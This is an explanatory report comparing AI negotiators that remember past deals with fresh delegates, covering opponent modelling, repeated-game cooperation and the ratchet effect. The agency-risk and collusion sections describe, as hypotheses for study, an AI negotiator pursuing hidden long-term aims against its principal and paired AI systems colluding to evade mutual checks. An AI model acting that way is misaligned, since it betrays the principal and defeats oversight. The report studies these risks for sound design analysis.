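# Repeated negotiation with the same counterpart and the value of memory across deals

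## Negotiating with the same counterpart more than once

In a negotiation, parties with partly conflicting interests try to agree on terms that each prefers to no agreement. Many negotiations are between parties who have bargained before and expect to do so again. For example, a union and an employer negotiate successive wage agreements, and neighbouring states renegotiate fishing quotas every few years. Each side has learned something from earlier deals about how the other bargains, and one may owe the other a favour.

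An AI negotiator, unlike a human one, can be made to forget past negotiations. Whoever deploys it therefore has to decide whether it should carry what it has learned, its reputation and its goodwill from one deal to the next, or start each deal fresh under limited instructions. The principal is the person or organisation the negotiator bargains for, and the counterpart is the party it bargains with. The negotiator's mandate is the principal's instructions and limits for a deal. A session is one negotiation, from the first offer to agreement or failure.

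### A contract for gloves

For example, a group of clinics might buy examination gloves from the same supplier every quarter. The two sides bargain over the price per box, the delivery time and the payment deadline. Researchers call each of these an issue. The hypothetical figures below show the range on each issue and how much each side cares about it.

| Issue | Best for the clinics | Best for the supplier | Clinics' weight | Supplier's weight |
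|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per box | $4.00 | $5.00 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Delivery | 2 days | 14 days | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Payment | after 60 days | after 10 days | 0.1 | 0.4 |

The usual way to score a contract, which Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues (2015), in *Learning about the opponent in automated bilateral negotiation*, set out in a survey of the field, is a weighted sum:

u(ω) = w₁e₁(ω₁) + w₂e₂(ω₂) + … + wₙeₙ(ωₙ)

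Here ω is the contract, eᵢ is the score of the term chosen on issue i (from 0 to 1 in this example), and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. The result is a party's individual utility. The formula is easy to compute but cannot express links between issues, such as a clinic's preference for fast delivery only when its stock is low.

Suppose the two sides split every issue down the middle: $4.50, 8 days, payment after 35 days. Each gets a utility of 0.5, and the joint value, the sum of the two, is 1.0. Now keep the price at $4.50, but let the supplier deliver in 2 days and the clinics pay after 10. The clinics get 0.25 from price and 0.40 from delivery, 0.65 in all. The supplier gets 0.25 from price and 0.40 from payment, also 0.65. Joint value has risen to 1.30 because each side gave way on the issue it cared about less. That is creating value. If the price then drops to $4.40, the clinics gain 0.05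 and the supplier loses 0.05, which only divides the value that is already there. (Adding the two scores treats a point on one party's scale as equal to a point on the other's. That is a convention, and the tournaments between negotiating programs follow it under the name "social welfare".)

Advice for human negotiators also distinguishes creating value from claiming it. In *value creation*, the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School recommends adding issues, asking what matters to the counterpart and sharing one's own priorities. It also says that a negotiator still has to claim a fair share of the value the two sides create.

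Such trades require the two sides to negotiate both issues together. In *Multi-Issue Negotiation with Deadlines*, Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings (2011) mathematically compared three procedures: settling all issues as a package, settling them in parallel but separately, and settling them one after another. The package was best for each party in every setting they analysed. It was also the only procedure that always led to a Pareto optimal contract, meaning one that cannot be changed to benefit one side without hurting the other. The down-the-middle glove contract is not Pareto optimal, since both sides prefer the trade.

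Either side can also walk away. A party's reservation value is what it gets if there is no deal, so it is the least the party should accept. Suppose a wholesaler would sell the clinics gloves on terms worth 0.45 to them, and the supplier could sell the same stock elsewhere on terms worth 0.40 to it. If the clinics and the supplier agree on fast delivery and fast payment, any price between $4.00 and $4.90 gives each side at least its reservation value. But neither knows the other's reservation value, so neither knows how wide that range is.

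*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) simulates a year of online retail in which language models buy stock from suppliers. In one price-only case, a supplier opened at ¥149.81 for an item with a market price of ¥199.75. The lowest price it would accept, which was hidden from the buyer, was ¥101.27. The two sides therefore had ¥98.48 to divide, and a buyer who took the opening quote would have given the supplier about half of that. The same buyer and supplier closed nine deals on that item during the year.

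### Offers, deadlines and guesses

Most research on negotiating programs uses an alternating-offers procedure, in which one side proposes terms and the other accepts, makes a counter-offer or quits. The two take turns until somebody accepts or a deadline passes. If the deadline passes without a deal, both get their reservation values. Jonker, Aydoğan and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC)*, give two practical reasons for a deadline: talks might otherwise never end, and a program with unlimited time could discover the counterpart's preferences by trying a huge number of proposals. Deadlines also shift power. Fatima and colleagues illustrate this with two parties dividing a pie that shrinks by a factor δ each round, where both know everything and get nothing without a deal. With one round, the proposer can keep the whole pie. With two, the second party could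 refuse the first offer and take all of what remains, δ, so the opener has to offer δ at once and keeps 1 − δ. At δ = 0.9, the opener's share is 0.1 with two rounds and 0.91 with three.

Real bargainers rarely know enough to reason backwards like this, so they work with estimates. *A Negotiator's Backup Plan* (2024) calculates the value of an uncertain offer as its utility times the probability that the counterpart accepts, plus the reservation value times the probability of ending up without a deal. Suppose the clinics have time for one last offer. A contract at $4.50, with fast delivery and fast payment, is worth 0.65 to them. If they put the chance of acceptance at 80%, the offer is worth 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.61. A contract at $4.20 on the same other terms would be worth 0.80, but with a 30% chance of acceptance that offer is worth only 0.555, so offering $4.50 is better.

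Suppose the clinics' buyer remembers from earlier quarters that this supplier tends to concede in the final hour, and raises the second estimate from 30% to 70%. The tougher offer is then worth 0.695 and becomes the better choice, even though the gloves and both sides' preferences are the same as before.

### Learning within a session and between sessions

Such an estimate can come from today's talks or from earlier ones. Within a session, the evidence is the sequence of offers. If the supplier keeps insisting on payment after 10 days but moves freely on delivery, payment probably matters more to it. Many programs do little more than count how often each term recurs in the counterpart's offers. They have plenty to count, because two programs may exchange thousands of offers in under a minute, whereas two people may exchange as few as ten, as Baarslag and colleagues point out.

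Learning between sessions means changing behaviour because of information recorded in earlier ones. Renting (2025), in *Learning in automated negotiation*, reserves the term "learning agents" for programs that do this. Only this kind of learning matters to the choice between carrying memory over and starting fresh. Learning within a session and learning between sessions tend to use different tools. Bayesian updating, which revises the probability of each hypothesis about the counterpart as offers arrive, needs no training phase and suits a single session. Neural networks usually need a record of past negotiations.

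A developer can train a program against a set of practice opponents before deployment. The program may then negotiate well but still have no information about the particular supplier it faces.

The simulated year in *E-Commerce Bench* shows what a buyer can gain by learning between sessions. Each new order for the same item opens a new session with the same supplier, whose floor price stays the same. An honest supplier never sells below its floor, so a buyer who once paid ¥110 knows that the floor is ¥110 or lower. Each lower price the buyer gets reduces that upper limit. The simulation does not show buyers their closed deals again, so a model has to record past prices itself to use them later. This knowledge can also become useless, because suppliers leave the market after a hidden number of orders.

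### What can pass from one deal to the next

The most obvious thing to carry over is a counterpart model, an estimate of what the counterpart wants, how it concedes and what it will accept. Jonker and colleagues note that a negotiator can learn from past sessions what a counterpart prefers and what leads it to concede, such as the other side's moves or the passage of time. SuperAgent, a tournament program that Renting describes, divided each session into time slots and stored the average value of the offers it received in each. In later sessions it used those averages to decide how much to demand at each stage.

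Tuned tactics are changes a negotiator makes to its own behavior. Another program in the same tournament, Tjaronchery10Agent, refused to concede in its first few sessions with any opponent. If it got poor results after three such sessions, it softened its approach to that opponent and could soften it again later. A program can do this with only a record of what worked, without estimating what the other side wants.

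Promises and favours create obligations as well as information. A supplier that rushed out extra gloves at no charge during a winter flu wave may expect some patience over a late shipment in spring. The contract probably doesn't mention the favour, so the buyer can return it only if someone remembers it or wrote it down.

Rapport is harder to store. *Principal agent theory*, from the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School, cites a 1993 role-play in which Margaret Neale and Kathleen McGinn found that pairs of friends reached higher joint gains than either strangers or married couples. Greater closeness therefore does not always raise joint gains. This report refers to rapport, trust and owed favours as relationship capital, meaning whatever exists between two parties that affects their later deals.

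Finally, a negotiator's reputation is what other people believe about it based on its past conduct, and it spreads to people who have never dealt with that negotiator. Erasing the clinics' files would not change the supplier's opinion of the clinics. Fan and colleagues include a little of this in their simulation by giving each supplier's language model the history of its deals, but fixed rules, rather than the model, set the supplier's prices.

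### Three designs

A persistent negotiator stores information from earlier deals and changes its behaviour because of it. The buyers in *E-Commerce Bench* have the means to do this, since each can keep up to 20 notes, which it writes, revises and deletes itself. The notes remain when older parts of the buyer's working text are removed.

A fresh delegate starts each deal with a mandate and no memory of earlier deals. For the gloves, the mandate might put delivery speed first, cap the price at $4.90 and forbid any commitment beyond the quarter. *Business Negotiation Techniques and Dealmaking*, from the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School, similarly advises human principals to write out which responsibilities an agent does and does not have, and to give the agent a ranked list of their interests. Most early negotiation tournaments restarted every program before each session, so their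 entrants were fresh delegates. A fresh delegate may still be an expert bargainer, because the restart erases its memory of past deals but not its training.

In the remaining design, the principal keeps and edits a file on past dealings, called a principal-held record, and gives it to a fresh delegate at the start of a session. The clinics' file might list the last four prices and the winter favour but omit a buyer's guess about the supplier's finances. The delegate can report back after the session, but the principal decides what enters the file. In the 2021 tournament, the organisers similarly shut each program down after a session and gave its saved settings to a new copy. They allowed changes to those settings only in separate learning phases. However, the program's own code made the changes, so in terms of control the format was closer to a persistent negotiator.

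*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026), a paper on overlooked hazards in AI systems, lists four points at which an organisation can govern stored memory: writing, retention, retrieval and deletion. A persistent negotiator may handle all four itself. If the principal holds the record, the principal controls them. If a fresh delegate works without a record, there is no stored memory to govern.

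### Two sources of agency risk

Agency risk is the risk that a delegate acts against its principal's interests or pursues aims beyond its mandate. Part of this risk has existed for as long as people have delegated. Principal-agent theory, which economists and others developed in the 1970s, starts from the observation that a delegate may have different preferences, incentives or information from the principal.

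A delegate can put its own interests first. In *is your agent faulty*, the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School describes purchasing agents who focus fanatically on price, partly because of how their superiors evaluate them. In the glove example, such a buyer might agree to $4.20 a box with delivery in 14 days and payment after 10 days. That contract is worth 0.40 to the clinics, less than the 0.45 they would get by walking away and buying from the wholesaler, but it looks like a success on a report that lists only prices.

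A delegate's interest in future deals can also benefit the other side. MWI's *principal agent negotiation strategies* describes a sports agent who may not want to drive a hard bargain for the present client because the agent expects to work with the same buyer again. Bargaining less hard can be sensible when the principal wants a lasting relationship, but it is disloyal when the delegate does it to protect its own future dealings at the principal's expense. An outsider may be unable to tell which is happening.

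Legal scholars have begun to apply these ideas to software. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) covers unequal information, authority, loyalty and delegation to further agents. It warns that ordinary monitoring may fail when AI agents work at unprecedented speed and scale or act in unintuitive ways. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) finds that computer scientists have studied incomplete instructions closely but have developed too little theory about loyalty and the position of third parties, which would include a negotiator's counterpart.

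The other part of agency risk, specific to AI, is that a system might have aims that outlast its task. *Scheming AIs* (2023), a study of whether AI systems might feign good behaviour during training to gain power, calls these "beyond-episode goals". An episode is roughly the span over which training rewards a model's behaviour. In practice, a system without such goals does not choose actions for their effects after the episode ends. A glove-buying system with such goals might accept a worse price in March to secure something in June that the clinics never asked for.

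Long-term planning is not in itself a sign of trouble. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) expects demand for systems that plan far ahead, because people and institutions have long-term objectives. It also suggests that such systems are more likely to want to keep power for a very long time, while short-sighted ones would give it up once they were done with it. The clinics can give a system a long-term aim by writing "protect the relationship with this supplier" into its mandate, but agency risk begins when the system has a long-term aim of its own.

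Memory and long-term aims are separate properties. A negotiator can keep ten years of price history and care only about the present contract, and a system with no memory could still act for the sake of later events. But memory can create risks even without a hidden aim. *Artificial Id* (2026), a paper on AI agents that persist and adapt, points out that when the state that shapes an agent's behaviour carries over between tasks, failures can carry over too. If the clinics' negotiator wrongly notes in spring that the supplier will never go below $4.70, it may overpay in summer and again in autumn.

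## The case for a negotiator that remembers

At a first meeting, a negotiator may know nothing about the counterpart's preferences or tactics, and can only study the offers as they arrive. Aydoğan, Fujita and colleagues (2021) write in *ANAC 2017* that at later meetings "it can act more strategically by exploiting its previous negotiation experiences". They organise the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC), an annual tournament for negotiating programs, and made learning from past sessions the theme of the 2017 league. *The current state of automated negotiation theory* (Vente, Kimmig and colleagues, 2020) lists the long-term perspective, which includes doing well over many encounters, as one of three main obstacles to wider use of such programs.

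### Estimating preferences from offers

The most useful thing to remember is probably what the counterpart wants. Many programs estimate this with a counting method called a frequency model, which *Rethinking Frequency Opponent Modeling in Automated Negotiation* (Tunalı, Aydoğan and Sanchez-Anguix, 2017) explains step by step.

The program scores each term within an issue by counting how often it appears in the counterpart's offers and dividing by the count of the most common term. If a counterpart negotiating over laptops proposes Dell 20 times, Mac 15 times and HP 10 times, the estimated scores are 1, 0.75 and 0.5.

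To estimate how much each issue matters, the program starts with equal weights. It raises an issue's weight whenever the counterpart leaves that issue unchanged from one offer to the next. Suppose the glove supplier makes these five offers:

| Offer | Price per box | Delivery | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5.00 | 14 days | after 10 days |
| 2 | $5.00 | 12 days | after 10 days |
| 3 | $4.90 | 10 days | after 10 days |
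| 4 | $4.90 | 8 days | after 10 days |
| 5 | $4.80 | 6 days | after 10 days |

Payment stays the same in all four steps between the first offer and the fifth, price in two and delivery in none. If every issue starts with a weight of 1/3 and gains 0.1 for each unchanged step, the totals are 0.73 for payment, 0.53 for price and 0.33 for delivery. Rescaled to add up to 1, they become 0.46, 0.33 and 0.21. The supplier's true weights are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, so the estimate wrongly puts payment above price. But it correctly puts delivery last, which is enough for the clinics to ask for fast delivery and offer fast payment in return.

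The method assumes that the counterpart concedes steadily, explores different offers instead of repeating a few, and gives least ground on what it values most. Tunalı and colleagues point out that many modern programs don't behave this way. If a counterpart repeats one offer for a long time, every issue gains weight at the same rate and the estimated weights drift back towards equality. Late in a session, a counterpart may also give way on an important issue and make up the loss on several minor ones. Their version therefore compares blocks of offers instead of single pairs and gives less weight to evidence from late in the session. It estimated preferences more accurately in their experiments.

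Even the simple version tends to do better in practice than Bayesian models. Tunalı and colleagues attribute this partly to its weaker assumptions about the counterpart's behaviour. The simple version also runs faster, which leaves time to try more offers.

### Using the estimate in the next session

The clinics needed five offers from the supplier to reach that estimate. Five offers are negligible when two programs negotiate, but they are half the session with a human sales manager who makes only ten. A negotiator that has kept the estimate can open the next quarter's talks by proposing 2-day delivery and payment after 10 days, which leaves only the price to settle.

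Sometimes this makes the difference between a deal and no deal. Suppose each side's outside option improves to 0.55. Splitting the difference on delivery and payment gives a joint value of 1.0 at any price, but the two sides need at least 1.1 between them, so they will walk away unless they find the trade before the deadline. With the trade and a price of $4.50, each gets 0.65.

Baarslag and colleagues list reaching agreement sooner and having fewer failed negotiations among the benefits of counterpart models. One method in their survey trains a small neural network on the offers that proved acceptable in past negotiations, then uses it to test new offers before making them. The counterpart can benefit too. Renting notes that when the two sides' interests partly align, adapting to the other side makes them more likely to reach an agreement and to find terms that are good for both.

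A buyer who knows what a supplier wants in a glove contract still knows little about what it will want in a syringe contract. The way the supplier concedes may carry over better. In *ChargingBoul*, Shymanski (2025) describes a program that relearns preferences in every session but saves a summary of how the counterpart conceded. After a session, ChargingBoul splits the list of the counterpart's offers in half and counts the distinct offers in each half. If the later half has more, the program adds one to an index and repeats the process on that half. An index of 5 or more means the counterpart made most of its new offers at the very end.

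Against such a late conceder, ChargingBoul plans to concede just as late. At time t, which runs from 0 to 1, it aims for a utility of

g(t) = m + (1 − m)(1 − t^(1/E))

where m is the lowest target, normally 0.5, and a smaller E delays concessions. The program sets E to 0.2 × 2^(5 − index). With 90% of the time gone, it still aims for 0.70 if the index is 5, and for 0.94 if the index is 7. Against a counterpart whose offers improved earlier in the session, it keeps its usual E but lowers m to 0.4, to make a deal more likely. At a first meeting it has no index to use and follows a default plan.

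A stored model can also mislead. Aydoğan, Fujita and colleagues (2019), in *ANAC 2018*, warn that opponents may change their behaviour between sessions even though their preferences stay the same. Baarslag and colleagues describe the counterpart's strategy as a moving target because it may shift in response to the negotiator's own offers. The negotiator therefore has reason to keep updating the model and to trust it more on preferences than on tactics.

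A negotiator that forgets is at a disadvantage if the other side keeps records. According to Baarslag and colleagues, a program that never adapts becomes exploitable once its opponent has seen enough of its behaviour to predict it. If the clinics' delegate gives way in the last hour every quarter, a supplier that keeps good records will learn to wait. A negotiator with memory could notice that the supplier was waiting and change its timing. Randomness is another defence. PonPokoAgent, an entrant in the 2017 league, chose one of five bidding patterns at random at the start of each session so that opponents could not learn its strategy from earlier sessions.

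### The prospect of another deal

Memory can also change how honest the two sides are with each other. Suppose that in each quarter's talks, the clinics and the supplier can each state their priorities honestly or exaggerate them. If both are honest, they find the good trade. If only one is honest, the other takes advantage. The payoffs below, in points, form a prisoner's dilemma, with the clinics' payoff listed first.

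| | Supplier is honest | Supplier exaggerates |
|---|---|---|
| Clinics are honest | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Clinics exaggerate | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single deal, each side does better by exaggerating, whatever the other does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the other side is honest, and 1 instead of 0 if the other side exaggerates. Both sides therefore exaggerate and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had been honest.

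Now suppose they expect to meet every quarter with no fixed end, and each is honest until the other exaggerates, then exaggerates in every later deal. Let δ be the value today of one point in the next deal. It is below 1 because people prefer to be paid sooner and because there may be no next deal. Let T be the payoff from exaggerating to an honest partner (5), R the payoff from mutual honesty (3), and P the payoff when both exaggerate (1).

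Staying honest is worth R + δR + δ²R + …, which equals R/(1 − δ). Exaggerating now brings T once and P ever after, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Honesty is at least as good if

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ)

Multiplying by (1 − δ) gives R ≥ T − δ(T − P), and therefore

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

Exaggerating gains 2 points today and loses 2 points in every later deal. Discounted to today, those losses total 2 points at δ = 0.5, which exactly offsets the gain, and 18 points at δ = 0.9, which far outweighs it.

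The condition is easier to meet if other suppliers hear what happened. Suppose the clinics also buy from two other suppliers every quarter, and both respond by no longer being honest with the clinics. The clinics then lose 6 points a quarter instead of 2, and a δ of 0.25 is enough to keep them honest. In *Human-like Agents for Repeated Negotiation*, Mell (2017) proposes that negotiating agents should take account of such reputation effects and of long-term relationships.

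All of this assumes that each side recognises its partner and remembers what the partner did. If the clinics send a new delegate every quarter that always starts out honest, the supplier can collect 5 points each time by exaggerating, and no value of δ makes honesty the better choice. If the new delegate always exaggerates instead, each side gets only 1 point a quarter. A supplier that could return each quarter under a new name would also escape punishment.

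The same threat can be used against the clinics. Aydoğan and colleagues warned entrants in the 2018 league that if a program uses what it has learned to exploit its opponents, "they may reciprocate in a similar way next time", which leaves everyone worse off. ParsAgent3, an entrant in the previous year's league, did something similar. It measured how much the value of each opponent's offers had varied in the previous session. If the range was below 0.3 on the utility scale, it classed the opponent as hard-headed and refused to concede in the current session. So a program that had refused to concede in one session could face the same refusal in the next. How much a program loses by being tough depends on how many counterparts keep such records, as the organisers also noted.

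### When both sides know which deal is the last

The argument so far assumed no fixed end. Suppose the clinics and the supplier sign a framework agreement for exactly eight quarterly deals. In the eighth, neither side has later deals to protect, so both exaggerate. In the seventh, both know the eighth will go badly whatever they do, so neither gains anything by being honest. The same reasoning applies to every earlier deal, back to the first. By this logic, a known last deal prevents cooperation from the start, however good the two sides' memories are.

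Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) noted in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* that people in experiments nevertheless tend to cooperate for at least part of such a game. They attribute this to players being slightly unsure what kind of partner they have. Suppose the supplier thinks there is a small chance, q, that the clinics' negotiator can only play tit-for-tat, which means starting out honest and then copying the supplier's previous move. A calculating negotiator now has a reputation to protect. If it exaggerates after the supplier has been honest, it gains once but reveals that it is calculating. By the backward reasoning, both sides then exaggerate in all the remaining deals, and the negotiator gets only the payoff from mutual exaggeration. If it imitates tit-for-tat instead, the supplier has a reason to stay honest, because honesty works well against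 a real tit-for-tat player. Imitation is therefore the better choice when enough deals remain.

Kreps and colleagues proved that the number of deals in which either side defects has an upper limit, which depends on q and the payoffs but not on the length of the relationship. They scaled the payoffs so that mutual cooperation is worth 1, mutual defection is worth 0, defecting against a cooperator is worth a, and cooperating against a defector is worth b. If the two sides avoid arrangements they could both improve on, nobody defects while more than 1 + (2a − 4b + 2q)/q deals remain. The glove payoffs on this scale are a = 2 and b = −0.5, so if the supplier puts q at 10%, the threshold is 63 deals.

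For quarterly contracts that is almost 16 years, so the theorem would guarantee nothing to a pair with eight deals left. It is more informative for businesses that trade every day. The limit is also loose. In an example from Kreps and colleagues, the formula gives a limit of ten deals, although defection should occur only in the last one. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Andreoni and Miller tested the theory directly in an experiment and found that it predicted behaviour well.

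A small doubt about when the relationship will end can have a similar effect, and few buyers and suppliers know exactly which order will be their last. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that cooperation becomes possible if the number of rounds falls very slightly short of being common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when both sides know it, know that the other knows it, and so on.

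But these results show only that cooperation is possible. Under what game theorists call the "folk theorem", sufficiently patient players in an endless game can sustain almost any pattern that gives each of them more, on average, than it could secure alone. Exaggerating in every deal is also stable, since neither side gains by being honest on its own. A lopsided pattern can be stable too. Suppose the clinics are always honest while the supplier exaggerates in every second deal, and any departure from this pattern leads to permanent mutual exaggeration. The supplier averages 4 points a deal and the clinics 1.5. At δ = 0.9 the clinics do best to accept this, because rebelling would leave them with 1 point a deal. The memory that lets two parties punish dishonesty can therefore also keep one of them in a bad relationship.

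### Favours across deals

Two parties can also make trades across successive deals that they couldn't make within a single deal. Suppose the clinics need a rush delivery in winter. The supplier would lose 2 points by providing it, and the clinics would gain 6. In summer, the supplier is short of cash and would like early payment. The clinics would lose 2 points by paying early, and the supplier would gain 6.

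| | Clinics | Supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Winter: rush delivery | +6 | −2 |
| Summer: early payment | −2 | +6 |
| Both deals together | +4 | +4 |

Neither favour is worth granting on its own, but the two together leave each side 4 points better off. Memory lets the parties treat a winter deal and a summer deal as something like one package.

The supplier has to go first, and will do so only if it expects the clinics to return the favour. Summer is two quarterly deals after winter so, with δ as before, a point gained in summer is worth δ² in winter. The supplier gives up 2 points now to gain 6 later, which is worthwhile if 6δ² is at least 2, or δ is at least about 0.58. This holds only if the clinics do return the favour. Once they have their rush delivery, they only lose 2 points by paying early, so they have no selfish reason to agree to it if the summer deal is the last. If the two sides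 expect to keep taking turns, returning the favour keeps the next one available. The clinics then face the same choice the supplier faced in winter, and the same δ is enough.

Money can often replace the second favour. The clinics could pay a surcharge for the rush delivery, and any amount worth between 2 and 6 points would leave both sides better off within the winter deal. The case for trading favours is therefore strongest where a surcharge is hard to arrange, such as when a framework agreement fixes the price or when the parties are governments that would not pay each other for a concession. The two sides could also write both favours into one contract if they could foresee them, but a winter flu wave and a summer cash shortage are hard to predict, so the supplier has to rely on the clinics to remember what they owe.

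## The case for a fresh delegate in each deal

Someone at the clinics has to remember that they owe the supplier a favour, but a purchasing manager can keep track of the relationship and send a new delegate to each session. One reason to prefer this, from work on AI safety, is that a system with a short, limited task has little use for aims of its own. Another, from economics, is that a negotiator known to have a good memory can earn less than one that forgets.

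### Bargaining as a bounded task

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that highly capable AI need not take the form of a single agent that learns, plans and acts in pursuit of lasting goals. Developers could supply the same abilities as a range of services, each performing a task for a client. Such services typically deliver "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". One of his main examples is a translation system, which may draw on a vast knowledge of history and chemistry but whose job ends once it has turned one text into another.

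The clinics might likewise tell a delegate to agree on terms for this quarter's gloves by Friday, at no more than $4.90 a box, using a set amount of computing time. The delegate's work is over once the session ends, with or without a contract.

A negotiator can be capable without continuing to learn, even though the two go together in people. Drexler gives the example of a brilliant scientist who takes a drug that prevents new long-term memories from forming. The scientist could still solve hard problems, and we would still recognise their intelligence. AI developers routinely separate learning from capability by training a system and then releasing a fixed version. Drexler lists "checkpoint/restart", which means saving a system's state and later returning to it, among the ways to control what a system retains.

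A fixed version is also easier to test. If the clinics test a delegate in 1,000 mock sessions in March, the results still apply to the copy they use in June. A persistent negotiator may have changed its behaviour by then because of the spring deal, and nobody will have tested the changed version.

Fresh delegates can still improve over time. Drexler points to self-driving cars, whose makers pool experience from the whole fleet, train new software centrally and test it before release. N cars gather a given amount of experience in 1/N of the time one car would need. If a company runs negotiating software for 1,000 buyers who each hold four sessions a year, it can gather experience from 4,000 sessions a year. A persistent negotiator serving one buyer would need 1,000 years to complete as many.

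This weakens part of the case for memory, since general skills such as timing a concession can improve without any delegate remembering its own past. Knowledge of a specific supplier is harder to get this way, because it would enter the pool only if the software company trained on sessions with that supplier. The delegate would then have a memory of earlier deals, and the software company would control it.

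### Aims that end with the session

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has argued that a wide range of final goals would give an intelligent system reasons to preserve itself and acquire resources. Drexler replies that this applies to goals about the indefinite future. A system whose task ends on Friday would waste effort on a plan that brings no benefit until June, and developers who optimise for speed and cost will tend to remove the capacity for such plans. He makes the same point in a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, where he says that finishing an assignment on time and within budget is not an open-ended objective.

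The argument depends on what training has made the system pursue, which a restart does not change. If training has produced a hidden long-term aim, every fresh copy will have it, but without stored notes a copy will find it harder to continue a plan that an earlier copy began.

Drexler argues that forgetting also helps when several AI systems are supposed to check one another's answers. The checks fail if the systems collude. He argues that collusion is easier when the participants are few and similar, decide repeatedly, and can observe each other's actions. A fixed system that solves one problem after another with no memory in between instead makes "history-blind, single-move decisions". Drexler repeats this argument in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) and adds free communication to the conditions that help collusion.

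Two AI negotiators that meet every quarter fit most of that description. There are only two of them, they may run on the same underlying model, they exchange messages freely, and each sees the other's offers. If both principals judge their negotiators by how quickly they close deals, the pair could settle into a habit of easy agreements on poor terms. Restarting them both would make that habit harder to form. But it would also weaken good cooperation, because the prospect of another deal supports the bad habit and also keeps the clinics and the supplier honest with each other.

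Somebody still has to plan for the long term. In the 2025 essay, Drexler divides large projects into separate jobs. AI models compete to propose plans, people choose among them with AI advice, specialised systems carry out the chosen plan in steps, and other systems monitor the results. For the clinics, several models might draft purchasing plans for the year, and the manager might pick one that accepts a slightly higher price in return for guaranteed winter deliveries. A fresh delegate would negotiate each quarter's contract within that plan, and a separate system would check the contract against the budget. Elsewhere, Drexler illustrates this kind of arrangement with travel planning, where the software proposes options and the bounded task is making the reservations.

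The division makes sense if, as Drexler argues, speed matters most in tactical decisions and quality matters more in strategic ones. Exchanging offers before a deadline is tactical, while the manager can take a week over a strategic decision such as whether to stay with a supplier for another year.

Drexler writes that there is no bright line between safe services and unsafe agents, and that linked services might develop unintended agent-like behaviour. A series of fresh delegates that leave notes for one another could be an example of this.

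Negotiation also differs from translation because a supplier, unlike a text, may bargain differently if it knows that the buyer will remember. This can be a reason for the buyer to use a delegate with no memory of earlier deals.

### How a good memory can lower profits

Economists call the problem the ratchet effect. In a planned economy, a factory manager who beat this year's target could expect a higher one next year, so had reason to hold back. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole analysed the effect formally in 1985. *Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics* (Hart and Tirole, 1988) covers a seller who deals repeatedly with the same buyer, when only the buyer knows what the product is worth to them. The buyer's choices partly reveal that value over time, and the seller may be unable to promise not to exploit it.

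In lecture notes, Liang presents the model with two types of buyer, no production costs and a shared discount factor. Two deals are enough to show the effect. Suppose a unit is worth 100 to the buyer with probability 0.7 and 60 with probability 0.3, and the value is the same in both deals. Money received in the second deal is worth 0.9 times as much today. In each deal the seller names a price, and the buyer takes it or leaves it.

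In a single deal, the seller does best by charging 100. A price of 100 sells 70% of the time and brings in 70 on average, while a price of 60 always sells but brings in only 60. A seller that forgets therefore charges 100 twice and expects

70 + 0.9 × 70 = 70 + 63 = 133

Now suppose the seller remembers and sets a first price that only a high-value buyer would accept. If the buyer accepts, the seller learns that the unit is worth 100 to them and charges 100 next time. If the buyer refuses, the seller concludes that it is worth 60 and charges 60.

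A high-value buyer who sees this coming has two options. Accepting a first price of x gains 100 − x now and nothing later. Refusing gains nothing now, but 100 − 60 = 40 in the second deal, which is worth 36 today. The buyer accepts only if

100 − x ≥ 0.9 × 40 = 36

so x can be at most 64. At that price the seller expects 0.7 × 64 = 44.8 from the first deal. In the second it gets 100 from a high-value buyer and 60 from a low-value one. That averages 88, or 79.2 in today's money. The total is 124, which is 9 less than the forgetful seller expects.

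No other first price avoids the loss. If the seller charges 60, everyone buys but the seller learns nothing about them, so the total is 60 + 63 = 123. Insisting on 100 brings in at most 88, because most high-value buyers would refuse. The size of the loss depends on the mix of buyers. If 80% of them were high-value, memory would cost the seller 18. If only half were, the seller would charge 60 in both deals and expect 114, with or without memory.

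*Conditioning Prices on Purchase History* (Acquisti and Varian, 2001) gives a more general result for rational buyers whose valuations stay constant. A monopoly seller who can commit to a pricing policy could set prices that separate high-value from low-value customers, but never gains by doing so.

Memory hurts the seller but raises the expected joint value from 133 to 149.2, measured in money. When the seller remembers, a high-value buyer gains 36, and a low-value buyer, who never buys from the forgetful seller, gets a unit in the second deal. A principal who wants the largest total would therefore choose differently here from one who wants the largest share.

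The same arithmetic applies to a buyer that remembers past deals. Suppose the clinics name the price for a unit worth 100 to them, and the supplier's cost is 0 with probability 0.7 and 40 with probability 0.3. A low-cost supplier that accepts a low price reveals its cost and can expect to earn nothing next time, so it will refuse any first price below 36. In the simulated retail year of *E-Commerce Bench*, buyers could profit from remembering low prices partly because fixed rules set the suppliers' prices. A supplier that looked ahead would have been more careful about revealing the lowest price it would accept.

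### Buyers who don't look ahead

The argument depends on the buyer thinking about the next deal. A short-sighted high-value buyer accepts a first price of 100 because refusing brings nothing today. The seller then gets 70 from the first deal. It now knows which buyers will pay 100, so it gets 79.2 from the second.

| | Seller expects | High-value buyer gains |
|---|---|---|
| Seller forgets | 133 | 0 |
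| Seller remembers, buyer looks ahead | 124 | 36 |
| Seller remembers, buyer is short-sighted | 149.2 | 0 |

Most sellers face a mixture of short-sighted and far-sighted buyers. Suppose a share n of high-value buyers is short-sighted and the seller opens at 100. If the far-sighted ones wait for the lower price, the seller expects 54 + 95.2n, which is more than 133 only when n is above about 0.83. So even a fairly small minority of far-sighted buyers can make forgetting the better policy. Individual shoppers often don't know whether a shop is using their purchase history, and many may be short-sighted. A sales team that meets the clinics every quarter has more reason to look ahead.

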